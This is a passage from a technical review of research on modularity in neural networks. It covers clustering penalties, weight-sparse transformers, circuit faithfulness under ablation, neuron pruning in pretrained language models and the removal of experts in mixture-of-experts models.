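A more direct approach is to choose the clusters first and train the network to keep them apart. Golechha and colleagues defined clusterability as the share of a layer's total squared weight that lies inside clusters:

*C* = (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² for *i* and *j* in the same cluster) / (sum of all *W*ᵢⱼ²).

For *k* arbitrary clusters of equal size, *C* is about 1/*k*. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss minus λ*C*, where λ sets how much clustering counts relative to prediction. The measure resembles the graph cuts described earlier, but its formula is smooth, so gradient descent can optimise it.

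Ordinary networks showed little clustering on this measure. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, reached 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. Two passes of further training with the new term raised those figures to 0.98 and 0.97. Arbitrary groups of neighbouring neurons worked about as well as natural clusters once training had finished, so the researchers didn't need to find natural clusters first.

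They also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It solved the task completely with no weights left between clusters in any weight matrix. The waves in its embeddings looked much like those in an ordinary network, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm with very different wiring. An obvious next experiment is to check whether each imposed cluster ends up with its own frequencies.

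Golechha and colleagues tested four clusters for specialisation with two kinds of ablation. They set one cluster's activity to zero to see whether it was necessary for recognising a class, and set the other three to zero to see whether that one was sufficient on its own. In the CIFAR-10 classifier trained to form clusters, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks.

The extra training made the wiring much more modular but didn't make the groups of neurons more specialised. Arbitrary groups in an ordinary classifier also specialised in particular classes, so the truck result can't be credited to the extra training, as it might have been if only the clustered network had been tested.

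The evidence for specialisation was even weaker in the language models. Gemma, an open model from Google, showed hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry question, with or without the clustering term, and the clustered version performed worse. For about 80% of the examples, no single cluster in layer 5 of the clustered GPT-2 could make the correct prediction on its own, a worse result than in the ordinary version. The paper also reports how many clusters can each handle an example, but this result is hard to use because the main text and appendix give opposite interpretations of the same figure.

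The 80% isn't proof that the clusters depend on one another, for at least two reasons. First, setting three quarters of a layer's neurons to zero can feed misleading values to later layers, as Li and Janson showed for smaller ablations. Second, the clustering term separates groups within each weight matrix but doesn't require the groups in one matrix to line up with those in the next, so two clusters can have no direct connections in one layer and still combine in another.

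The clearest benefit of clustering was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that contributed nothing to recognising it. The circuits left in the ordinary network had, on average, 61% more parameters than those left in the clustered network. They report that connections between clusters made up only 0.37% of all parameters, and infer that training had reorganised the circuits rather than merely deleting a few unused connections.

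That inference is reasonable for these small classifiers, but a circuit can be smaller without being more separate, as in the invented network S. Showing modularity would also require that the circuits for different classes overlap less, or fall into groups that overlap little with each other.

### Training with very few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models without predefined clusters. After every training step, only the largest weights in each matrix are kept and the rest are set to zero. Training starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

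The pruning method looks for the smallest circuit that reaches the target loss of 0.15 nats, fixing every deleted unit at its average over the pretraining data. This is better than using the average over the task's examples, which could supply information that all those examples share.

One of the simplest circuits predicts whether a Python string should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 units and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the predicted closing mark.

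Even this circuit isn't isolated from the rest of the model. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. The core of a second circuit, which counts nested brackets, has 283 such connections. Ablation shows that each circuit can do its task alone, but its units have many connections that other tasks may use. The tests don't show whether removing one task's circuit harms performance on the other 19. The paper acknowledges that concepts often remain spread over units that also do other work, especially for more complex tasks.

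The roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models could arise mainly because the sparse model's neurons line up with the computation, rather than because sparse training makes a network far more modular. A dense model could perform an equally separate computation along a direction that involves hundreds of neurons. A circuit found by removing neurons would then be large, as in the earlier example where two separate tasks shared two neurons.

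A second experiment in the paper gives some support to this explanation. The experimenters trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. The dense model therefore appears to represent the type of quotation mark as a direction, even if no small set of its neurons represents it. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

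Training a model to be sparse can give very different results from pruning a dense model afterwards, because sparse training affects what each neuron represents, while pruning can only remove neurons that training has already produced. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of similar ability, and that it was difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

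Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training usually lowered the overall loss but enlarged the circuits, so comparisons of circuit size between models should account for how long each one trained.

### Small circuits that may misrepresent the network

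A circuit can be small, readable and accurate without being faithful, that is, without performing the task the way the intact network does. Some interpretability researchers have run into this problem when pruning graphs of a language model's computations. In a very large graph, a search can find sets of important units whose effects cancel, and switch off a whole set at once. With enough such sets to choose from, the few units that remain can produce almost any result the experimenter wants.

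Ablation can make one unit look like the whole circuit even when other units have larger effects on the output. Suppose three units contribute to the log-odds of the right answer. Unit A adds 2, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3. The intact network has log-odds of 2 and a loss of 0.13 nats. Switching off B and C together leaves the loss unchanged, so A looks sufficient. Switching off only A raises the loss to 0.69, so A also looks necessary. But B and C each change the log-odds by more than A does. Switching off only B lowers the log-odds to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31.

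The critics propose fixing this by letting an adversary choose which of the discarded units to switch off. The experimenter selects the units to keep, and an optimiser then searches for the subset of the others whose removal raises the loss most. In the example, it would switch off B and leave C on, which exposes the problem. The adversary needs restrictions, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in individual inputs. One possible restriction is to make it use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs.

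The sufficiency and necessity ablation tests in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* can't rule out this kind of cancellation, because unit A passes both. The paper says that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and suggests that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. This method replaces activity on one input with activity from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the proposed explanation is right.

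The bracket-counting circuit is a better answer to the critics because it led to predictions about the intact model. The model has to close either one list or two nested ones. According to the proposed explanation, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting.

If nesting is detected from an average, two changes to the input should cause mistakes. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make a simple list look nested, while a very long list should dilute it and make a nested list look simple. Both changes caused the predicted mistakes. The dilution worked on the complete model without any ablation and on dense models of similar ability. A circuit that reached its target loss through accidental cancellation would be unlikely to predict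 these mistakes.

This is good evidence for the main mechanism in one circuit, but it covers only a small part of the paper's results. The researchers examined three of the 20 tasks by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because their circuits looked simple. Their account of bracket counting leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in the pruned circuit. For most of the other tasks, the evidence for faithfulness comes mainly from pruning and mean ablation. OpenAI has released the sparse models and their circuits, so other researchers could run the adversarial test on all 20 tasks.

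## Removing neurons from pretrained language models

Developers train most language models only to predict text, which doesn't explicitly reward separate parts. It is hard to tell whether such parts form anyway, because the published results appear to conflict. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, altering 0.1% of a model's neurons harmed tasks of one kind about ten times as much as tasks of other kinds. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, pruning the neurons that mattered least to Python code worked no better than random pruning after some retraining. Both results can be right, because the experiments removed very different amounts of the network and measured different things.

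### Plotting one skill against another

In 2023, an interpretability researcher made an early attempt to prune language models so that they could no longer predict computer code but could still predict other text, and then tried the reverse. The models came from Meta's OPT and Galactica families and had between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. The other text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents.

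To find the neurons that mattered more for code, the researcher counted how often each MLP neuron's output was positive on code and on general text, then pruned the neurons with the highest ratio of code count to general-text count first. For attention neurons, whose outputs don't pass through a nonlinear function of their own, the ratio compared other statistics of their activity. The researcher pruned in steps and recalculated the ratios after each one, because backup parts sometimes take over from ablated ones.

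The result is a pruning trajectory, which plots the accuracy that remains on general text against the accuracy that remains on code. The intact model is at the top right. If pruning harms both skills equally, the path runs diagonally down to zero. If pruning removes code first, the path drops almost vertically before it turns left. The area under the path summarises its shape. If *x* and *y* are the shares of the original accuracy that remain on general text and on code, then

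*A* = 2 ∫ *y* d*x*, and separability = |*A* − 1|.

*A* is 1 if the path is diagonal, 0 if pruning removes all the code ability before it reduces accuracy on general text, and 2 if it removes all the general-text ability before it reduces accuracy on code. Suppose the first round of pruning leaves 90% of the accuracy on text and 50% on code, the second leaves 70% and 10%, and the third leaves none on either. *A* is then 0.34, and the separability is 66%.

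For code against general text, separability was about 65% to 75% in the larger models and 45% to 65% in the smaller ones. It was much lower for Python against code in general, at about 20% to 35% in the larger models, and in the smallest ones the path looked almost the same as with random pruning. Pruning MLP neurons separated the skills better than pruning attention, so the researcher suggested that MLPs are more task-specific and attention heads more general.

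These percentages are rough, as the researcher acknowledged. The main problem is that they measure accuracy instead of loss. One of the scores counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten most likely. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.90 to 0.05, it may well stay in the top ten even though the loss has risen by 2.9 nats. The area also gives a lot of weight to models that pruning has already badly damaged. In the example above, 70% of the horizontal axis lies beyond the point where the model has lost 30% of its accuracy on general text.

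Other flaws bias the figures in different directions. The Pile contains code, so removing the ability to predict code also lowers the score on "general" text, which makes the skills look less separable than they are. The percentage compares each path with a perfect diagonal, although the path from random pruning would be a better baseline. Some scores excluded the 50 most common tokens, but the researcher had changed datasets without updating that list. Accuracy sometimes rose after further pruning, so the paths weren't smooth.

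In a side experiment, the researcher removed 2% of the MLP neurons and 1% of the attention neurons from an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, choosing those most active on toxic comments. The share of generated comments that were toxic fell from 5.1% to 0.2%, while the loss on the Pile rose by only 0.04 nats. With further pruning, however, the average toxicity score rose again. Pruning can apparently be quite selective when it removes few neurons, even if it isn't when it removes more.

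### Mistral and a vision transformer

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied a similar method to more kinds of text. They compared each MLP neuron's average activity on a narrow dataset with its average on a broad one, then removed the neurons whose averages differed most until accuracy on the narrow dataset had fallen by a chosen amount. For Mistral 7B, a 20% drop required removing an average of 3.4% of the MLP neurons. Using the same drop for every narrow dataset makes the side effects of removing neurons easier to compare.

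The side effects were mostly on related subjects. Removing neurons chosen on PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, lowered Mistral's scores on exams in professional medicine, genetics, anatomy and college biology. But removing neurons chosen on legal opinions had little effect on the professional law score, and removing neurons chosen on philosophy papers harmed predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than removing neurons chosen on those proceedings did. After code neurons were removed, the abstract algebra score rose to 118% of its original value, which may be noise because that test has only 100 questions.

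The study also covered a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same basic design. Here too, removing one class's neurons also harmed performance on related classes, such as fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles. Removing class A's neurons could harm class B more than removing class B's neurons harmed class A. The damage was fairly selective with a target drop of 50%, but much less so at 80%. Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, were still passing on a strong signal about the target class, so they had to remove many more MLP neurons to suppress it.

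The researchers then repeated the selection on untrained networks with random weights. Classes and types of text shared selected neurons in a similar pattern to that in the trained networks, although training reduced many of the extreme overlaps and raised some between related classes. The researchers read this as weak support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that useful subnetworks exist before training. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs cause similar activity in almost any network. For example, two sets of medical abstracts share most of their vocabulary, so they tend to activate the same neurons even when those neurons do nothing useful.

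Overlap between sets of neurons chosen by activity is therefore poor evidence of learned modules unless it exceeds the overlap in an untrained network. However, when Pochinkov and colleagues grouped each layer's neurons by the similarity of their input weights, the neurons selected for a class fell into fewer groups in the trained networks than in the untrained ones. This difference was clearest in the early layers of the vision model and in the early and late layers of Mistral.

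### Skills that share neurons

*On the creation of narrow AI* studies whether pruning can turn a general model into a specialist. To see what might prevent it, the researchers built a task whose skills they could control. The input is a string of control bits and task bits, and each control bit that is on selects its own small set of task bits. The network has to output the parity of all the selected task bits, which is whether they contain an odd number of ones. The problem is simple when only one control bit is on. When several are on, the network could find the parity of the larger set by combining the answers to the simple problems.

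In the first experiment, four control bits each pointed to four task bits, so the combined problem covered 16 task bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple problems and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined problem within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined problem alone learned it within that limit. The researchers suggest that the networks compute the simple parities first and then the parity of those. If so, the combined skill contains the simple ones, and no set of neurons could perform it without them. A high loss on one skill after removing another's neurons may reflect this kind of dependence rather than badly chosen blocks of neurons.

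The second experiment used two families of skills that shared no control bits or task bits. Control bits 0, 1 and 2 belonged to the first family, and 3, 4 and 5 to the second. A network could have solved each family with its own neurons, but the trained networks were densely connected, with no obvious division. The researchers removed neurons in order of their importance to the first family's combined problem, and accuracy on that problem fell quickly.

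At higher levels of pruning, a further 1,000 steps of training on the first problem restored the model's ability to solve it. That is too little training to learn the problem from nothing, which means much of the original mechanism must have survived. But after the heaviest pruning that still allowed the first family's problem to be restored, the second family's problem could often be partly restored as well. The degree of entanglement between the two varied a lot between training runs, and in some runs pruning for one family permanently removed the other.

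This result is useful because the tasks were independent. The experiment shows only that removing neurons is an unreliable way to separate two skills. Skills can share neurons without one helping with the other, and their computations may still be separable, since they may occupy different directions in the same neurons, as in the earlier example with two neurons and two tasks.

More training could make the division cleaner. The researchers trained the network further on the first family's problem with a penalty on each neuron's weights:

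penalty = λ Σ_g √(Σ_i θ_i²),

where *g* runs over the neurons and *i* over the weights that belong to each one. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, this one pushes all of a neuron's weights to zero together. Afterwards, the network could lose more neurons without harm to the first family, and the second could not be restored at any level of pruning. The penalty had rearranged the network, though, so this is evidence that a specialist can be made, and not that one was already there.

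The researchers then pruned MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B and measured its loss on Python files. Without the penalty, the loss rose quickly even at low levels of pruning. Training with the penalty flattened the curve but slightly raised the starting loss. Further training on Python recovered much of the performance lost to pruning, even in the model never trained with the penalty. After this further training, random pruning did about as well as pruning by score, so the researchers conclude that the model doesn't seem to divide into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least that the division can't be found with their score.

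The second version of that conclusion is safer, because their score measures how much a neuron matters to Python, whether or not it also matters to everything else. A neuron that handles common English words would score highly, since Python files contain comments and variable names. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the pruned language models only on Python. Their curve therefore shows how widely the skill is spread over neurons, but not how selective those neurons are. The 2023 experiment ranked neurons by a ratio between two kinds of text, which is a better way to look for specialized neurons.

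### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Much smaller sets of neurons are enough if the skill is narrow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed the others at their average activations. They then tested the altered model on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence patterns.

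They scored the circuits by faithfulness, using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. A value of 1 means the circuit alone gives the same logit difference as the full model. With only the circuit switched off, the value should be near 0, meaning the rest of the network can't do the task without it. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons came close to both ideals. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units.

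The circuits were this small partly because the researchers used the neurons inside each MLP, before the layer mixes their outputs and writes the result to the residual stream. Earlier work often used the mixed outputs, and those circuits were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each inner neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Nothing comparable encourages features to line up with individual mixed outputs.

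Second, they changed how they estimated a neuron's importance. The usual method averages the gradient at several points between the two sentences in a pair. Their method treats each nonlinear step as linear when calculating the gradient, so it needs only one calculation per sentence. They used this approximation only to rank neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. With this ranking, neurons gave circuits about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Researchers had developed sparse autoencoders partly because they thought neurons were too tangled for this purpose.

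The experiment shows sparsity, like the flat curve of the invented network S, but it doesn't show that the 200 neurons form a module. The task was only to choose between two forms of the same verb, which requires much less than reading or writing a sentence. The circuit's units are all MLP neurons, so the attention heads presumably kept running and could still carry information from the subject to the verb. If the averages came from sentences of the same pattern, the 200 neurons needed to supply only what differed between those sentences, mainly whether the subject was singular or plural. The experiment also measured no other tasks, so the same neurons may serve many of them.

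### Four kinds of task in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* does test selectivity, and on a much larger scale. It covers six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains. Eight are language tasks, such as choosing the plural of an invented word, and 20 are formal reasoning tasks, including arithmetic, logic and reading short programs. Nine concern the physical world (does a rubber duck float?) and nine concern people (how does someone feel after losing a competition?). The researchers took the domains from neuroscience, which associates each with a different network in the human brain.

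Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". A neuron's score for the task is

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and also affects the answer. The researchers calculated the scores at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

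They first compared the sets for different tasks by measuring their overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 23% of their neurons, so most of the top neurons differ from task to task even within a domain. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its four groups largely matched the four domains.

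They altered the neurons selected for one task while the model did a different task, using counterfactual ablation, which replaces the neurons' values with those from the alternative version of the prompt. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
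|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Over all the tasks, scores fell 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. The pattern appeared in all six models, and the permutation test gave *p* < 0.0001. For social reasoning alone, the difference wasn't statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.07 and 0.15), so the case for a separate social module is weaker than for the other three.

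The permutation test rules out chance, but things other than modules could produce the pattern, such as similarities between tasks in the same domain. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several differ only in whether the prompt has two numbers or three, or gives them as digits or words. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. Neurons that respond to these similarities would raise the within-domain figures, and shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this. Repeating the comparison without near-duplicates, or between arithmetic and logic only, would help.

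Shared vocabulary could also explain the overlap within each domain, since physical tasks mention objects and social ones mention feelings. The researchers checked this with GPT-2, which does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks but presumably has some representation of what the words mean. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is suggestive, though a weaker model may also represent the vocabulary less well. In a separate analysis, overlap still followed the domains after allowing for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

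### Three ways to switch off the same neurons

The replacement value matters even more here than in the earlier examples. The alternative prompt has a different answer, so its values push the model towards the wrong answer as well as deleting information, which inflates the drops within a domain. They may also make the drops across domains too small. "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar will have nearly the same value on both. Replacing one value with the other hardly alters the neuron, so the arithmetic task appears not to need it, even if it does.

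The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with zero and mean ablation, which avoid both problems because they replace a neuron's value regardless of what the prompts have in common. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points.

| Domain | Alternative prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
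| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Mean or zero ablation of a domain's neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, whichever domain the neurons came from. The effect is therefore still selective under these methods, which is the paper's best evidence that the result isn't a product of the prompt pairs. But with mean ablation, the drops within a domain are only about a third to an eighth of their original size. For physical reasoning, accuracy falls by 1.8 points within the domain and 0.6 in other domains. Most of the ability remains without these neurons, either because other neurons also support it or because later layers compensate.

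The researchers also varied the share of neurons they removed. This gives something close to an ablation-loss curve, but with only four points and with accuracy instead of loss. These results are again for Qwen2.5-32B, and the values come from the alternative prompts.

| Neurons altered | Fall within domain | Fall in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
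| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The ratio falls steadily, and the paper infers that the most selective neurons are at the top of the ranking. But the gap in percentage points grows from 13.8 to 26.4. Removing neurons further down the ranking still does more harm within the domain than outside it, but it does considerable harm everywhere. A ratio can be large mainly because its denominator is close to zero, so it is better to report both the ratio and the gap.

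### Grammar against everything else

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), an earlier study of a similar question, reached a more cautious conclusion. It compared formal skills, which concern the correctness of language, with functional skills, which concern its use. The main experiments covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included recalling capital cities, tracking which object is in which box, and the task about Mary and John.

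For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs (a circuit) that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried values from an altered prompt. The circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of the connections on average. If formal skills formed a module, their circuits should overlap a lot with one another and little with the circuits for functional skills. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Almost all the overlaps were higher than random selection would give, but there was no sign of a distinct region for grammar.

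The researchers suspected that all the tasks shared some basic components. Every MLP layer did appear in every circuit, linked by connections running through the whole depth of the model. Removing this shared part from the comparison at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The researchers also tested symbolic arithmetic and repeating random tokens, in case the functional tasks overlapped with the formal (grammar) tasks only because they were written in English. These new tasks overlapped with the formal ones about as much as the English functional tasks had.

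Hanna and colleagues got a different result in a second test, where they ran each task with another task's circuit and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. Circuits for formal tasks recovered a median of 11% on other formal tasks, and circuits for functional tasks recovered 14% on other functional tasks. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The division was clearer when they built the circuits from whole heads and MLPs, or from single dimensions of those components' outputs.

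They argue that this test is more informative because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most, while overlap counts every connection equally. That seems right, but recovering 11% of another task's performance still means failing at that task. The results show that formal tasks resemble one another more than they resemble functional tasks, but not that there is a grammar module that could do all the formal tasks on its own.

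Hanna and colleagues' overlap figures partly agree with those from the six larger models. Language tasks in the larger models overlapped by 9.9% on average, which is no more than the 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues found between formal tasks. The studies differ in the overlap between groups, which was 1.0% for language in the larger models and 0.11 in the smaller ones. One likely reason is that the study of larger models used the neurons inside MLPs, while Hanna and colleagues used connections, whole components or the mixed outputs, which Arora and colleagues found to give much larger circuits. Larger circuits can include more of the parts that every task uses. The models and tasks also differed, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that changed only the unit.

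### Why the results seem to disagree

How easily a skill can be separated from the rest of the network probably depends a lot on how broad the skill is. Choosing between "has" and "have" depends on one fact about the sentence. To predict a Python file, the model has to match brackets, follow variable names, finish English comments and guess numbers. Many of these abilities are also needed for other kinds of text, and a set of neurons that covered them all would include much of the network. The 2023 results fit this explanation, since code was fairly easy to separate from general text and Python was hard to separate from other code.

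The experiments also differ in the kind of test they use. In those with prompts, researchers chose a skill, built pairs of prompts to isolate it, and, in the 46-task study, kept only pairs that the model had answered correctly. The scores mostly exclude components used for both prompts in a pair. On running text, the loss includes every token, even those that depend on several skills at once. Selective neurons may exist in both settings, but they will account for a much smaller part of the loss on running text.

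Selectivity also depends on the share of neurons removed. In the 46-task study, the contrast between domains was strongest at 0.05% and much weaker at 5%. The image classifier lost selectivity when its target drop rose from 50% to 80%. *On the creation of narrow AI* reports pruning 30%, 63% and 80% of a language model's MLP neurons, far beyond the range in which anyone has found strong selectivity. A model could easily have a few thousand specialised neurons and a much larger number that serve many skills. Such a model would look modular when 0.1% of its neurons were removed but not when 50% were.

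Accuracy may also understate damage to other skills. The 46-task study counts an answer as right if the model gives it a higher probability than the alternative. If ablation lowers the log-odds of a right answer from 5 to 0.5, the answer still counts as right, but the loss from choosing between the two rises from 0.007 to 0.474 nats. A fall of half a percentage point in accuracy in other domains could therefore accompany a considerable rise in loss.

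None of these experiments measures cross-entropy loss on several skills across a range of ablation sizes. The 46 tasks would be a good starting point because the rankings already exist and the models are open. An experimenter could remove increasing shares of each domain's neurons, using mean or optimal ablation, and record the loss in nats on all four domains and on ordinary text. If the specialised neurons are a small addition to a shared network, the domain's own loss should at first rise much more than the other losses, which should start to catch up as the ablation reaches the shared neurons.

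## Removing whole blocks: neuron groups and experts

The experiments on language models so far used a ranking to choose which neurons to remove. Removing blocks requires deciding which neurons belong together, and the developers of some models have already done this. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of its MLPs with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. If experts were modules, the modules in these models would already be separated.

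### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router, which multiplies the layer's input *x* by a learned matrix to give every expert a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights *g*ᵢ(*x*) that add up to 1. The layer runs the *k* experts with the highest weights, and its output is

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over those *k* experts,

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. OLMoE, one of three models studied by Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, has 16 layers of 64 experts and runs eight per layer for each token.

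Such a layer is block-sparse by design. Switching off the 56 experts that the router didn't choose for a token can't change the layer's output, so a per-input curve for that layer stays flat until 87.5% of its experts are off. This flat stretch isn't evidence of modularity, because a router that sorted tokens alphabetically would produce it too. Training also usually includes a term that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally, whatever structure the text has. Even if the router always sends Python to the same experts, other experts might process it equally well, or the same experts might also process French.

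Engineers who shrink these models often use routing statistics to decide which experts to delete. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict how much removing an expert affects the loss. At 200 token positions in each of five layers, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as how often the router chooses an expert or how large its output is. They removed the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one, and compared the losses. Four statistics, three models and five layers gave 60 comparisons. The largest average difference was 0.222 standard deviations, and no comparison met their criterion, which required two statistical tests to agree.

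As a control, they ranked the experts by the router's weight for that particular token. In OLMoE's last layer this gave a difference of 0.231 standard deviations, which they count as a real signal. But its *p*-value on the second test was 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01, so the difference seems to fail the same criterion that ruled out the 0.222 result. The audit therefore shows that routing statistics are weak predictors at best, but it doesn't show that the weight for the token is a better predictor.

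Engmann and colleagues also measured a block-by-block curve. For each token, they removed OLMoE's active experts in one layer at a time, starting with the one the router weighted most. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 tokens.

| Experts removed (of 8) | First layer | Tenth layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
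| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

They read the small rises in the earlier layers as redundancy. The rises may be small partly because only one layer was damaged, so the residual stream carried information past it and later layers could compensate. No later layer can compensate for damage to the last one, which might be why it is the most fragile. Rare failures also don't show up in the averages. With seven experts off in the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats, but for 5% of tokens the rise was about 2.6 nats or more.

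Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that the expert is a valid unit of analysis. They took 30 OLMoE experts, each with an automatically generated description, and wrote prompts in which the expert should promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was the largest direct contributor in its layer to that word's logit, or among the top eight. Because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, a top-eight rank may show little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The descriptions therefore seem to predict routing well, but the test did not involve removing any experts.

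*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) removes single experts. Deleting one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. If "brain" were the correct next word, the loss would rise by about 1.39 nats. The expert clearly matters for this prompt, but testing whether it is selective would also require prompts on other subjects.

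### Dividing a dense layer into blocks

Researchers can also draw blocks in an ordinary model, where every neuron runs for every token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, did this with T5, a family of language models from Google that use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron often outputs exactly zero, and setting it to zero then changes nothing. In a T5 model with 700 million parameters, fewer than 5% of the MLP neurons were active on 90% of inputs. The difficulty is to gather the active neurons into a few blocks:

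1. For each pair of neurons in a layer, multiply their outputs on every training input where both are active, and add up the products.
2. Treat these sums as the strengths of links in a graph, and divide the neurons into equal blocks of 32 so that the links between blocks are as weak as possible.
3. Train a small network, the router, to predict each block's total activity from the layer's input.
4. For each input, run only the blocks with the highest predicted totals.

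The router learns from activity rather than from correct answers, so it avoids the misleading searches that a per-input mask can allow. The models kept over 95% of their original performance with 10% to 30% of the MLP parameters in use. Zhang and colleagues also tried random blocks to find out how much the grouping mattered. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the 700-million-parameter model with 20% of its neurons running. "Actual activity" means that they computed the whole layer first and kept the most active blocks.

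| Blocks | Selected by | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Actual activity | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Grouped | Actual activity | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | Router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Grouped | Router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

With the best selection, performance fell by only 0.3 to 2.2 points even with random blocks. Most of the retained performance therefore comes from sparsity, as in the invented network S. On the sentence-inference task, an average input activated about 100 of a layer's 4,096 neurons, while the selected blocks contained about 800. Grouping helped more when the router selected the blocks, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, presumably because a block's activity is easier to predict when its neurons tend to fire together.

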